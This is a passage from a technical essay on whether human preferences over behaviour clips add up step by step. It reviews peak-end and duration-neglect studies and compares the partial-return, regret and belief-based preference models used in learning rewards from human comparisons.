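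The preference in this example is additive because, judged from the first day, playing on day k adds 0.5ᵏ and working adds 0.3 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, whatever the agent does on other days. But the rewards change with the date in a way that no single discount factor can reproduce. A state that records the date would be enough here, whereas the robot with the two cloths has to remember what it did.

### What a richer state costs

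Someone could object that all these counterexamples depend on a state that leaves out relevant history. If the state records which cloth was used first, a reward for using the other one solves the problem. For many attitudes to risk, adding the total reward so far to the state is enough. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that uses this running total for goals such as keeping the return within a given range.

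The objection is correct for finite trajectories and preferences that satisfy the four original axioms, since a state that contains the entire history makes every reward Markovian. But such a state is very large. A task with twenty two-way choices has 1,048,576 possible histories, and a yes-or-no fact can pick out any subset of them, so there are 2^1,048,576 such facts. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) notes this double-exponential growth and adds that designers often use domain knowledge to choose the relevant facts. To choose them, someone has to know what the person's preferences depend on.

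In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out the smallest state that a given preference requires. The theory covers decisions over a finite number of periods by people whose patience and attitude to risk change with their past. One function reduces the uncertain future to a single number, and a second combines that number with present consumption. Both may depend on the history. Expected summed reward is the special case in which the first function takes an average and the second adds.

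In Haskell's construction, two histories can share a state if they end in the same physical state, each future plan is as good after one as after the other, and they remain equivalent after any identical next step. For example, if past coffees matter only through how accustomed someone has become to good coffee, one number can replace a list of every cup. Haskell proves that any other state that supports the same step-by-step calculation must separate every pair of histories that this one separates. If no two histories meet the conditions, the state is the whole history. Even with the right state, the preferences may not be expressible as a sum of rewards, because the function that combines present and future need not add them.

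Rewards that rely on limited forms of memory still cannot express some preferences. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on counting how many times the agent has reached a state, because it tracks the relevant history with a finite-state automaton. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and proves that reward machines, linear temporal logic (a formal language for conditions on sequences of events) and rewards averaged over an infinite future can each express a task that the other two cannot.

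If a preference violates the axioms for gambles, no reward can express it, even one that remembers the whole history. Suppose a robot should deliver as many cups as possible while breaking at most half a cup per shift on average. Plan A delivers two cups and breaks one, and plan B delivers one and breaks none. The designer prefers B, because A exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot carries out its plan only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise stays idle. A then delivers one cup and breaks half a cup on average, which is allowed, while B delivers only half a cup, so the designer prefers A. This reversal violates the independence axiom, as does a similar example from Bowling and colleagues. The expected value of a utility function over histories cannot represent such a preference, so an expected sum of rewards cannot either.

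A record of the past also leaves out what could have happened instead. People often consider such alternatives when they judge a trajectory, so Pitis doubts that preferences over trajectories should satisfy independence without further assumptions. Someone who sees a robot walk through an open door may approve if the door can be reopened from the other side and object if it can't, even if the clip shows the same movements.

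## Do people judge an experience by the sum of its moments?

Psychologists have tested this by asking people how they feel from moment to moment, and then how good or bad the whole experience was. In the simplest additive theory, temporal integration, the badness of an episode is the area under a graph of discomfort against time. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, illustrate its appeal with a course of painful daily injections. Anyone who thinks nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted an additive measure of suffering. On any such measure, extra pain at the end of an episode can only make the episode worse, but people's judgements often violate this principle, which is called temporal monotonicity.

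### The peak-end rule

In a 1992 experiment by Carol Varey and Daniel Kahneman, people judged how unpleasant an episode had been for someone else. They saw that person's discomfort ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, at five-minute intervals during an ordeal such as listening to a loud drill. When Fredrickson and Kahneman reanalysed the data, the worst rating and the final rating, weighted equally, explained 94% of the variance in the judgements. The length of the episode explained only another 3%. They called this pattern the peak-end rule:

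remembered discomfort = (discomfort at the worst moment + discomfort at the final moment) / 2

Two of the episodes differed only in that one had an extra five minutes of milder discomfort at the end:

| Ratings | Sum | Peak | End | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The extra minutes raise the sum but lower the peak-end score, and people judged the longer episode to be less unpleasant.

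Duration neglect is the tendency to ignore how long an experience lasted. By itself, it matters little for comparisons between clips of equal length, because the average of the moments then ranks the clips in the same order as the sum. The peak-end rule is non-additive even when lengths are equal. For example, the episode (0, 4, 4) scores 4 and is better than (0, 8, 2), which scores 5. If both episodes begin with an 8 instead, (8, 4, 4) scores 6 and is worse than (8, 8, 2), which still scores 5. Once someone has suffered an 8, another 8 doesn't raise the peak, so only the ending affects the score. Changing the first moment therefore reverses the ranking of what follows, so preferential independence fails and no step-by-step rewards can fit, even if they differ by position.

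### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether people would choose extra pain for themselves in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand and then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to about 15 °C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. About seven minutes after the second trial, the students had to choose which trial to repeat, and 22 of them (69%) chose the longer one.

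The students had also reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, where it then fell by 2.65. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose it. The peak-end rule predicts both results, since without relief the two trials have about the same peak and the same end. The constant rating might have drawn attention to the peak and the end, so the researchers repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

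A sum could still fit these choices if the last 30 seconds earned a positive reward, but then the students should also prefer mildly painful water to no water at all. Comparisons between episodes of different lengths count against a sum only if we know the zero point, where a moment makes an episode neither better nor worse.

In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern among 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which uses shock waves to break up kidney stones. Patients' later judgements of the total pain correlated strongly with the pain at its worst and with the pain in the last three minutes. They did not remember long procedures as particularly unpleasant, although the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes.

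Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then changed how the procedure ended in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10). Afterwards they rated the total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 in the other group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, 53% returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the other group. That difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

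The trial is good evidence that endings affect memory, but it does not show that people prefer more pain. The modified procedures lasted 27.6 minutes on average, against 26.8 for the standard ones, and their average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying these figures gives about 97 units of total pain for the modified procedure and 99 for the standard one. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33), and only weakly with duration (0.10).

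### How far the rule holds

Fredrickson and Kahneman studied pleasant experiences as well as unpleasant ones by showing 32 students short films without a plot, such as an amputation or penguins diving off a glacier. Each film had two versions, one about three times as long as the other. Lengthening the unpleasant films raised the average rating of overall displeasure from 55 to 65 out of 100, but lengthening the pleasant films raised the rating of overall pleasure only from 50 to 53, which could have been chance. The peak and the end together predicted each student's ratings well, with average correlations of 0.78 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Duration had almost no correlation with the ratings after accounting for the peak and the end (0.06 and −0.02). Each student's correlations were based on only six films, so the averages are more informative than any one student's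 figures.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The peak-end score had a correlation of 0.58 with the overall judgement (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), so it explained about a third of the variance. Duration had essentially no effect. The peak-end score predicted judgements better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend did, but only about as well as the plain average of all the moments. An experience with a high peak and a high end usually has a high average too, so these correlations can't show whether people use the peak and end or the average. The negligible effect of duration is therefore much stronger evidence against adding up moments than the peak-end score's correlation with judgements is.

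Some studies have found limits to the peak-end rule. Mah and Bernstein (2019) found little or no peak-end effect for small, simple pleasures. Back and co-authors (2025) studied everyday well-being and found that the effects depended on how they worded the question and on whether a "peak" was a moment, a day or a week. A robot clip may be closer to a small, simple experience than to a colonoscopy. The person judging the clip also feels no pain, although the same was true of the people in the 1992 experiment.

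### Preferences for sequences and whole lives

People also have preferences about the order of future events. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked people about free restaurant dinners. Most of those who preferred French food to Greek wanted a single French dinner in one month rather than in two. But when they were to have both dinners, a month apart, a majority wanted the Greek one first.

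No discounted sum with a single discount factor fits both answers. Wanting the French dinner sooner implies a factor below 1, and saving the better dinner for last implies a factor above 1. A sum with a separate function for each month could fit both, since the two questions involve different alternatives to French food.

Another of their examples rules out even the looser sum. People chose whether to have a French dinner on the first or second of three weekends. When they would be eating at home on the third weekend, most chose the second. When the third weekend included a lobster dinner, a small majority chose the first, which spread the two treats out. Within each choice, the third weekend was the same in both plans, so under preferential independence it should have made no difference. An additive model can explain a preference for improvement by giving later weekends more weight, but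 it cannot explain a preference for spreading good things out.

Judgements of whole lives resemble judgements of painful episodes. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, had people read about a fictional woman who died suddenly and painlessly. In some versions she was extremely happy throughout, and in others she also lived five extra years that were pleasant but less happy. People rated the life with the extra years as less desirable. Doubling the length of a very happy life, from 30 years to 60, made almost no difference. Adding five years to a miserable life improved its rating if those years were bad but less miserable than the rest.

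### The case for adding up moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue that the value of an experience should be a sum over time even though people don't judge it that way. They separate decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad the experience feels. People can report experienced utility as it happens (instant utility) or afterwards (remembered utility). Total utility is a third quantity, which an observer calculates from the record of instant utility:

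U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that rescales it without changing how moments rank. A neutral moment has a value of zero.

The formula follows from a few conditions on how an observer ranks these records:

- Adding a neutral period to an experience doesn't change its value.
- Making a moment better never makes the whole experience worse.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that is better on its own makes the whole better, whatever the rest is like.

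The last condition resembles preferential independence, and the peak-end rule violates it. Under that rule, the episode 4, 4 is better than 8, 2, but adding an 8 to the start of both reverses the order.

The rescaling is necessary because a rating of 8 need not be twice as bad as a rating of 4. Suppose the observer judges that one minute at 8 is as bad as three minutes at 4. Then v must give the 8 three times the weight of the 4. Time is the standard of measurement here, as the hallway was in the cleaning robot example.

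The argument also places strict requirements on the measurements. Instant utility has to include everything that matters about the moment, such as dread, relief and pleasant anticipation. Its neutral point must stay the same across situations, and its levels must be comparable across experiences. Someone who thinks, as some philosophers do, that a life's value depends partly on its shape will reject the argument's third condition even if the measurements are perfect.

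The conditions apply to feelings rather than to the events that cause them. A second lobster dinner in a week may be less enjoyable than the first, and the formula accounts for this because the second dinner has lower instant utility. Feelings may also explain some preferences for sequences. Saving the French dinner for last adds a month of looking forward to it, which could increase the total.

So a sum of feelings need not be a sum of Markovian rewards for events. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed some students 33 seconds of a puppy playing with a flower and others 100 seconds of it. Pleasure averaged 1.7 on a scale from −7 to 7 at the end of the short version, but had fallen to −0.2 by the end of the long one. The content had hardly changed, so a reward that reproduced the students' feelings would have to depend on how long the film had been running.

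### Mistake or considered preference?

If someone picks the longer cold-water trial, a system that learns from choices could treat this as a preference to satisfy or as an error to correct. Kahneman and colleagues consider it an error. The students mostly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which is false, since it contained all the pain of the short one and more. None mentioned a benefit that would make the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that anyone would keep a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They did not test this, but they are very probably right.

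Poor memory is only part of the explanation. On average, the students judged the relative length of the trials correctly, but their choices were only weakly correlated with those judgements (0.16). In the 1992 experiment, people had another person's ratings in front of them and still judged the episode with extra discomfort to be less unpleasant. Relying on memory seems to make the neglect worse. When Fredrickson and Kahneman asked 96 other students to rank the films, the correlation between duration and the rankings of unpleasant films was 0.24 among students who knew about the task in advance, and 0.12 among those who had to rely on memory.

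The dinner plans are better evidence of a considered preference. People chose among complete descriptions of future events, so they could not have misremembered the events or miscalculated a total. An experiment on conversations also suggests that endings can matter because of what they mean. Fredrickson had students talk to a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Among students who believed the relationship was over, overall evaluations closely matched feelings during the last session. Among those who expected to meet again, the two did not match at all. The last session was equally recent for both groups, so recency can't explain the difference.

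Judgements of whole lives support both sides. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recounts his surprise that people still rated the longer happy life as worse when they judged both versions in succession. That makes an oversight less likely. But participants also said that the longer life contained less total happiness, which can't be right if the extra years were happy. They seem to have judged average happiness when asked about the total.

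People also have a reason to care about memories for their own sake, because they live with them for much longer than with the experience. Kahneman asked people to imagine painful surgery followed by a drug that would erase all memory of it. Most seemed fairly indifferent to the pain they would forget, according to LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. These were informal observations, and people who were actually in pain might answer differently.

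Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear which preference should count. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but many who had been through both versions of a procedure would choose the longer one again. A reasonable test is whether people would keep a preference once they understood the facts. They would probably keep the preference for spreading out dinners but not the one for the longer cold-water trial. A learning system can't apply this test from choices alone, because a mistaken judgement and a considered one can produce the same data.

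### Peaks and endings in reward learning

Few researchers who train reward models on comparisons discuss this evidence. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, are an exception. Their method sorts the steps of a trajectory into groups, gives each group a reward and adds up the rewards. They say this assumes that a viewer judges each step independently and then adds accurately, and that they chose it because it is simple and mathematically convenient, not because it has psychological support.

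To limit the distortions, Bewley and Lecue showed each pair of clips side by side instead of one after the other, so that neither clip could anchor judgments of the other. They also looped the clips endlessly with no time limit, which they hoped would partly reduce the peak-end effect, but they did not measure whether it did. Looping should help if viewers forget the middle of a clip, but it will help less if they remember the middle and give it little weight, as the 1992 experiment suggests they might. Looping also does not address a problem that Bewley and Lecue consider more fundamental, which is that viewers may judge what the agent nearly did, or what it seems about to do, instead of what it did.

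The moment at which people step in to correct a robot also reveals something about how they judge its behaviour. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. The method turns the period before each correction into comparisons between moments. One hypothesis is that the robot's behaviour seems steadily worse to the person until they intervene, so each moment is better than the next. The other, which draws on the peak-end rule, is that the behaviour seems to improve up to a peak and then get worse. The time of the peak isn't recorded, so the algorithm alternates between estimating it and fitting a value function to the resulting comparisons.

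Steady decline worked better than the peak-and-drop pattern on both tests. The first test was to infer where the person wanted the object to go, and the error (the divergence between the inferred and correct distributions of goals) was 0.16 for steady decline and 0.24 for peak-and-drop. The second was to predict how soon the person would intervene, and the average errors were 0.94 and 1.11 seconds. The order of events still mattered. When Wang shuffled the sequence of learned values, predictions of the intervention became worse for five of the six models.

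These results provide little evidence on whether the peak-end rule applies to robot behaviour. The rule describes how people judge an episode after it ends, whereas the peak-and-drop hypothesis describes how their opinion changes while they watch. A person could see the behaviour get steadily worse and still judge the whole episode by its worst and final moments.

Emotion researchers have used the rule to reduce the work of labelling emotions. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) built a tool that predicts where a video game player's emotions changed sharply, asks the player to label only those stretches, and fills in the rest by interpolation. In a study with 25 participants, this reduced mental workload without lowering the quality of the labels.

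A learning algorithm can also overvalue peaks even when its rewards are correct. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) had a small neural network estimate the returns of two ten-step paths. One path gave a reward of 2 at every step, for a discounted return of about 16. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps, for about 13. Under some settings of a method that passes credit back to earlier steps, the network valued the second path more highly because the single large reward changed its weights too much. The bias vanished when the researchers switched to an optimiser that scales down unusually large updates. They suggest that human peak-end effects may have a similar origin, but they tested only the network. If an agent trained on human comparisons favours peaks, that preference could therefore come from the training algorithm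 instead of the people who compared the clips.

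## Do people compare clips of behaviour by the rewards inside them?

A person who watches a short clip of a robot often knows things that the clip's rewards don't reflect. If the robot walks away from the sink it is supposed to reach, the viewer can tell that it will have to walk back. Partial return counts only the rewards in the clip, so it leaves this out. The main alternative, regret, includes it by measuring the expected return that the clip's actions gave up. Knox and colleagues, who proposed the regret model, tested both models on human choices.

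### From partial return to regret

Let V(s) be the value of state s, meaning the return that the best policy can expect from there onward. If chance plays no part, an action in state sₜ earns a reward rₜ and leads to a state worth V(sₜ₊₁). The best action would have preserved the full value V(sₜ), so the regret of the action is

V(sₜ) − [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)]

Now add up these regrets over a clip that starts in s₀ and ends in sₙ. The values of the states in between cancel:

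regret = V(s₀) − [partial return + V(sₙ)]

A clip has zero regret if every action in it was the best available, and positive regret otherwise. The preference model uses the same logistic function as the standard formula, but lower regret is better:

Pr(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches the sink. Two clips start four steps from the sink, where the value is −4. In clip A the robot takes two steps toward the sink, and in clip B it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard formula predicts an even split. But A ends two steps from the sink, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, while B ends six steps away and has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The robot loses one point for each step away from the sink and another for undoing it. The regret model gives A a 98% chance of being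 preferred.

The models differ in the same way on any task in which the reward stays constant until the end, such as chess or football. They can also rank clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding toward a brick wall it has not hit yet, and another that escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The partial-return model ranks the first clip higher because that car has lost nothing so far, while the regret model ranks the second higher.

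The two models agree about complete trajectories from the same starting point if chance plays no part. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for comparisons of whole trajectories for a similar reason, to reduce the errors that come from assuming the wrong preference model. But whole trajectories are harder to compare, and in a task like driving they can last for hours.

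### Good decisions and good luck

The derivation has to change when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs €2 and has a 1% chance of paying €100, and nothing else is at stake. Buying it loses €1 on average, so the best decision is not to buy. But a clip in which the ticket wins has a partial return of 98, so the formula above gives it a regret of −98, as if buying had been better than the best decision.

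Knox and colleagues correct for this by adding back the effect of luck, which is the difference between what the action led to and what it could be expected to lead to. The expected return of action a in state s is usually written Q(s, a), and here it is −1. The winning ticket was lucky by 98 − (−1) = 99, so its corrected regret is −98 + 99 = 1. A losing ticket has an uncorrected regret of 2 and was unlucky by 1, so its corrected regret is also 1. In general, if the action leads to state s′:

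V(s) − [r + V(s′)] + [r + V(s′)] − Q(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a)

The right-hand side is the negative of the action's optimal advantage. The regret of a clip is therefore the negative of the sum of its actions' optimal advantages.

This version assumes that people judge decisions and disregard luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is presented. For people who judge outcomes, the uncorrected formula fits better. With its sign reversed, it is the change in expected return:

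partial return + V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

This is the change in the total outlook during the clip, including the rewards collected on the way. A winning lottery ticket scores 98 and a losing one −2.

### A test with a delivery van

To compare the models on real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a van drives across a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the game. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A cell with a coin adds $1 and one with a roadblock subtracts $1.

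After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers removed 58 of the 143 participants for scoring low on a comprehension test, and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The other 50 gave 1,812 preferences.

Since the participants had learned the rewards, the researchers could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted the choices better. They measured the accuracy of the predictions with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to each actual choice. A lower loss is better. They tested every model on choices that they had not used to fit it.

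| Model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Even chances for every pair | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 |

The last model includes the other three as special cases. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the end state's value and −0.53 for the start state's value. The partial-return model sets both of these weights to 0, and the regret model sets them to 1 and −1. So participants gave the end state's value almost as much weight as the rewards inside the clip, and the start state's value about half as much.

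None of the models predicted individual choices well. A loss of 0.55 is roughly what a model would get by giving each actual choice a probability of 58%. Part of the reason is that participants could answer that two clips were equally good, and no model can get a loss below 0.69 on those answers. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree. This makes the test better at separating the models, but the losses therefore don't show how often partial return would be wrong about clips chosen at random.

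In a second test, the researchers held the difference in partial return between paired clips fixed, first at 1 and then at 2. In both groups of pairs, participants' preferences still correlated with the change in state value from the start of a clip to its end (a rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). This is more direct evidence than the losses, because someone who judged clips only by partial return would ignore that change.

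The researchers then hid the rewards from a learning algorithm, had it infer them from the choices under each model, and worked out the best policy for the inferred rewards. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model's policies were usually slightly better. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

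Partial return did this well only because the researchers collected extra data to help it. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7 after the first round of 1,437 preferences, while the one learned with regret scored 0.999. The second round added clips in which the game ended before the third step, and without those clips partial return failed as badly as before.

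### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

That failure has a mathematical explanation. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if we could work out which policies are best by having someone who follows the model give unlimited answers about every pair of clips of a given length. The inferred rewards may differ from the true ones as long as they lead to the same best policies.

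The regret model is provably identifiable, whether or not people's answers are noisy. Clips with zero regret, the lowest possible, are exactly those without mistakes, so the clips a person ranks highest show every action that is best in some state.

The partial-return model can fail in three situations:

- The answers contain no noise. Suppose a robot can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble that loses 10 or wins 11 with equal probability. A clip of a win beats a safe clip, which beats a clip of a loss. The answers would be the same if a win were worth 9, but then the gamble would lose half a point on average instead of gaining half a point.
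- The task can end at different times. Adding 2 points to the reward of every step changes the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't affect any comparison between them. But if each step on the way to the sink originally cost 1 point, it now earns 1 point, and the best policy is never to arrive.
- Each clip has only one step. The discount factor then has no effect on the comparisons, although it can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language models learned from comparisons of this kind, with a whole answer treated as a single step.

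Noise in people's choices solves the problem with the gamble, because how often people choose each clip shows how far apart the two clips are. But the learner then relies on people making errors at exactly the rates the logistic formula predicts. Knox and colleagues also construct an example of the noise-free problem in which nothing depends on chance.

A partial remedy for tasks that can end early is to fix the reward after the end at zero and compare clips that end at different times, as in the second round of the delivery experiment. This assumes that people see the time after the end as neutral, which may be wrong if finishing early frees the robot for other work.

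The theorem is a reason to prefer the regret model only to the extent that people's preferences follow it. In simulations on 100 random versions of the delivery task, each model learned from 3,000 comparisons generated by its own formula. The regret model led to near-optimal policies in 96 versions and the partial-return model in 91. When each model learned from the other's comparisons instead, the partial-return model did better than the regret model.

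Regret is also harder to compute. It depends on the best possible return from each state, which changes whenever the learner revises its estimate of the rewards. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again each time by preparing about 70 policies in advance and using whichever did best under the current estimate in place of the best policy. This was practical for a small grid with six kinds of reward, but they acknowledge that finding suitable policies may be difficult in complex tasks.

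### Regret is a sum too

The optimal advantage of an action depends only on the action and the current state. Regret, like partial return, is therefore a sum of Markovian terms, one for each step. The delivery experiment is good evidence that people consider what lies outside a clip, but it isn't evidence against additive preferences.

A learner that isn't given the rewards can reproduce the regret model's predictions with the standard formula by using each action's optimal advantage as that action's reward. The sums are then the same, and so are the predicted choices, but the values learned as rewards are actually advantages. The delivery experiment could distinguish the models only because the participants had learned a particular set of rewards beforehand.

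Like partial return, regret needs a state that includes everything relevant. In the coffee example, placing a cup on the empty table has a regret of 0, while using the last action to place a second cup has a regret of 10, so the two clips differ in regret even though they have the same partial return. But if the state records only the position of the robot's arm, pouring coffee into a cup and pouring it onto the table can have the same advantage, and therefore the same regret.

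The delivery game was unlikely to reveal interactions between steps. Coins stay in place after the van has passed, so nothing the van does at one step changes the reward for entering a cell later. The instructions also told participants to maximise money, which adds up by definition. Participants could still have judged clips by their worst and final moments, but the researchers fitted only additive models, so the results don't show whether anyone did.

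### Whose future counts?

Someone who cares about what happens after a clip has to imagine that future. In the regret model, they imagine that the best possible actions will follow. Other models use different assumptions about the future, and some also leave out the value of the start state.

The simplest alternative adds the end state's value to the partial return and ignores where the clip began. Three clips of the robot on its way to the sink show the difference:

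| Distance from the sink | Partial return | Regret | Partial return plus end value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 steps to 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| From 4 steps to 6 | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| From 8 steps to 6 | −2 | 0 | −8 |

Someone who follows regret is indifferent between the robots that approach the sink, because neither makes a mistake. Someone who adds only the end value is indifferent between the robots that finish six steps away, even though one of them walked in the wrong direction. The fitted weights in the delivery experiment put people about halfway between the two. But when Knox and colleagues learned rewards from the human choices, regret did at least as well as the end-value model with every amount of data.

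Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, generalise this alternative by replacing the true value of the end state with whatever value the person believes it has. They call the result the bootstrapped return:

partial return + V(sₙ), where V is the person's own estimate

Bootstrapped return is meant to separate what people want from what they believe. Imagine a grid with a treasure on the right. One clip shows a robot moving to the left edge, and another shows it getting closer to the treasure. A viewer who believes that the robot can leave through the left edge and reappear on the right may prefer the first clip. Suppose the grid doesn't actually wrap around, and the learner knows this. If the learner assumes the regret model, it has to explain the choice by inferring a large reward on the left. If it assumes bootstrapped return, it can infer instead that the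 viewer overestimates the value of the left edge.

Such a learner can distinguish rewards from beliefs by using pairs of clips that end in the same state. The viewer's estimate of the future is then the same for both, so any preference between them must come from the rewards inside the clips.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions, some reward function and some set of value estimates reproduce a person's choices between clips, and that any reward function that does so ranks infinite futures as the person does. The first assumption is that a Markovian reward function represents the person's preferences over infinite futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. They must imagine all these futures with the same policy and the same rules for how the world behaves, and the starting point must not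 matter in the long run. Since the first assumption already makes preferences over whole futures additive, the theorem is not evidence that they are.

They also simulated two people with the same goal on a 5 × 5 grid, one of whom wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered nearly the same rewards from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward range. It learned more slowly when the value estimates were larger, and faster when all the clips ended in the same state. No real people took part, so the experiment shows that the method can work despite false beliefs, but not that people choose by bootstrapped return.

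Assmus and colleagues object to regret because people may not know the best policy. Their 2026 algorithm, SP3O, assumes instead that people estimate how well the policy they are watching will continue to do. The score of a clip with L steps is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²rₗ₋₁ + γᴸ⁻¹Q̂(sₗ, aₗ)

where Q̂ is the person's estimate of the return from the last action onward if the robot keeps behaving as it has been. To compare a robot that approaches its goal with one that moves away, the viewer only has to extrapolate what they have seen.

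Because the estimate may be wrong, choosing a clip length involves a trade-off. The estimate counts for less in longer clips because it lies further in the future. If γ = 0.99, an error in the estimate has 96% of its weight in a five-step clip and 61% in a fifty-step clip. But longer clips mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with total viewing time.

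These experiments, too, used no human raters. A program calculated the preferences from the simulator's rewards, using the rewards the robot later received as the estimate of its future rewards. The program labelled each comparison 50 times so that the algorithm could measure how strong the preference was. SP3O's good performance on robot control is therefore not evidence that its preference model describes people.

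### What people believe about the agent

The delivery experiment partly answers the objection that people don't know the best policy. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad driving was easy to recognise but the best route was hard to find from most positions, and regret still predicted choices better than partial return did. But a small grid with known prices is much easier to judge than a game of chess or a car in traffic.

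Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more directly in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The researchers, two of whom helped develop the regret model, propose that people judge actions by what they believe the agent is capable of. Their preference model calculates an action's advantage under the policy that the person imagines the agent will follow, which need not be the best one. For example, a short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to swerve should prefer a longer road inland.

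The researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely. Others saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster, risking a bad outcome if it made a mistake, and the other drove more cautiously. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people.

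People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The control group did not differ significantly from either group. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so it may not describe their less certain choices.

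Both groups compared the same kinds of clips, so neither the rewards inside the clips nor the best possible driving can explain the difference, unless the video changed what people wanted. Watching a crash might make someone value caution in any car, whatever they think of this one. When asked which skills the car needed to learn, participants who had seen the crash raised more concerns about safety, but people who had become more worried about accidents in general might have given the same answers. An experiment that showed a different car crashing could test whether the video changed what people wanted or what they thought of this car.

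If beliefs about the agent do affect preferences, wrong beliefs can also make the agent perform worse. Dandekar and colleagues simulated a robot near a cliff and a rater, varying how often the robot moved at random and how often the rater assumed it did. When the robot moved at random half the time, it earned an average return of −7.36 with a rater who assumed the correct rate and −8.45 with one who assumed no random moves. When it never moved at random, it earned 7.92 with a rater who knew this and 3.47 with one who assumed random moves half the time. But the correct belief wasn't always best. When the robot moved at random 10% of the time, it earned 1.47 with a rater who assumed the correct rate and 3.11 with one who assumed no random moves.

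The researchers recommend showing raters representative examples of the agent's current behaviour before they compare clips. This would make their beliefs about the agent more accurate, but their preferences would then depend partly on its present abilities. A learner that assumed either partial return or regret under the best policy would attribute this influence to the rewards.

### When raters choose the lower score

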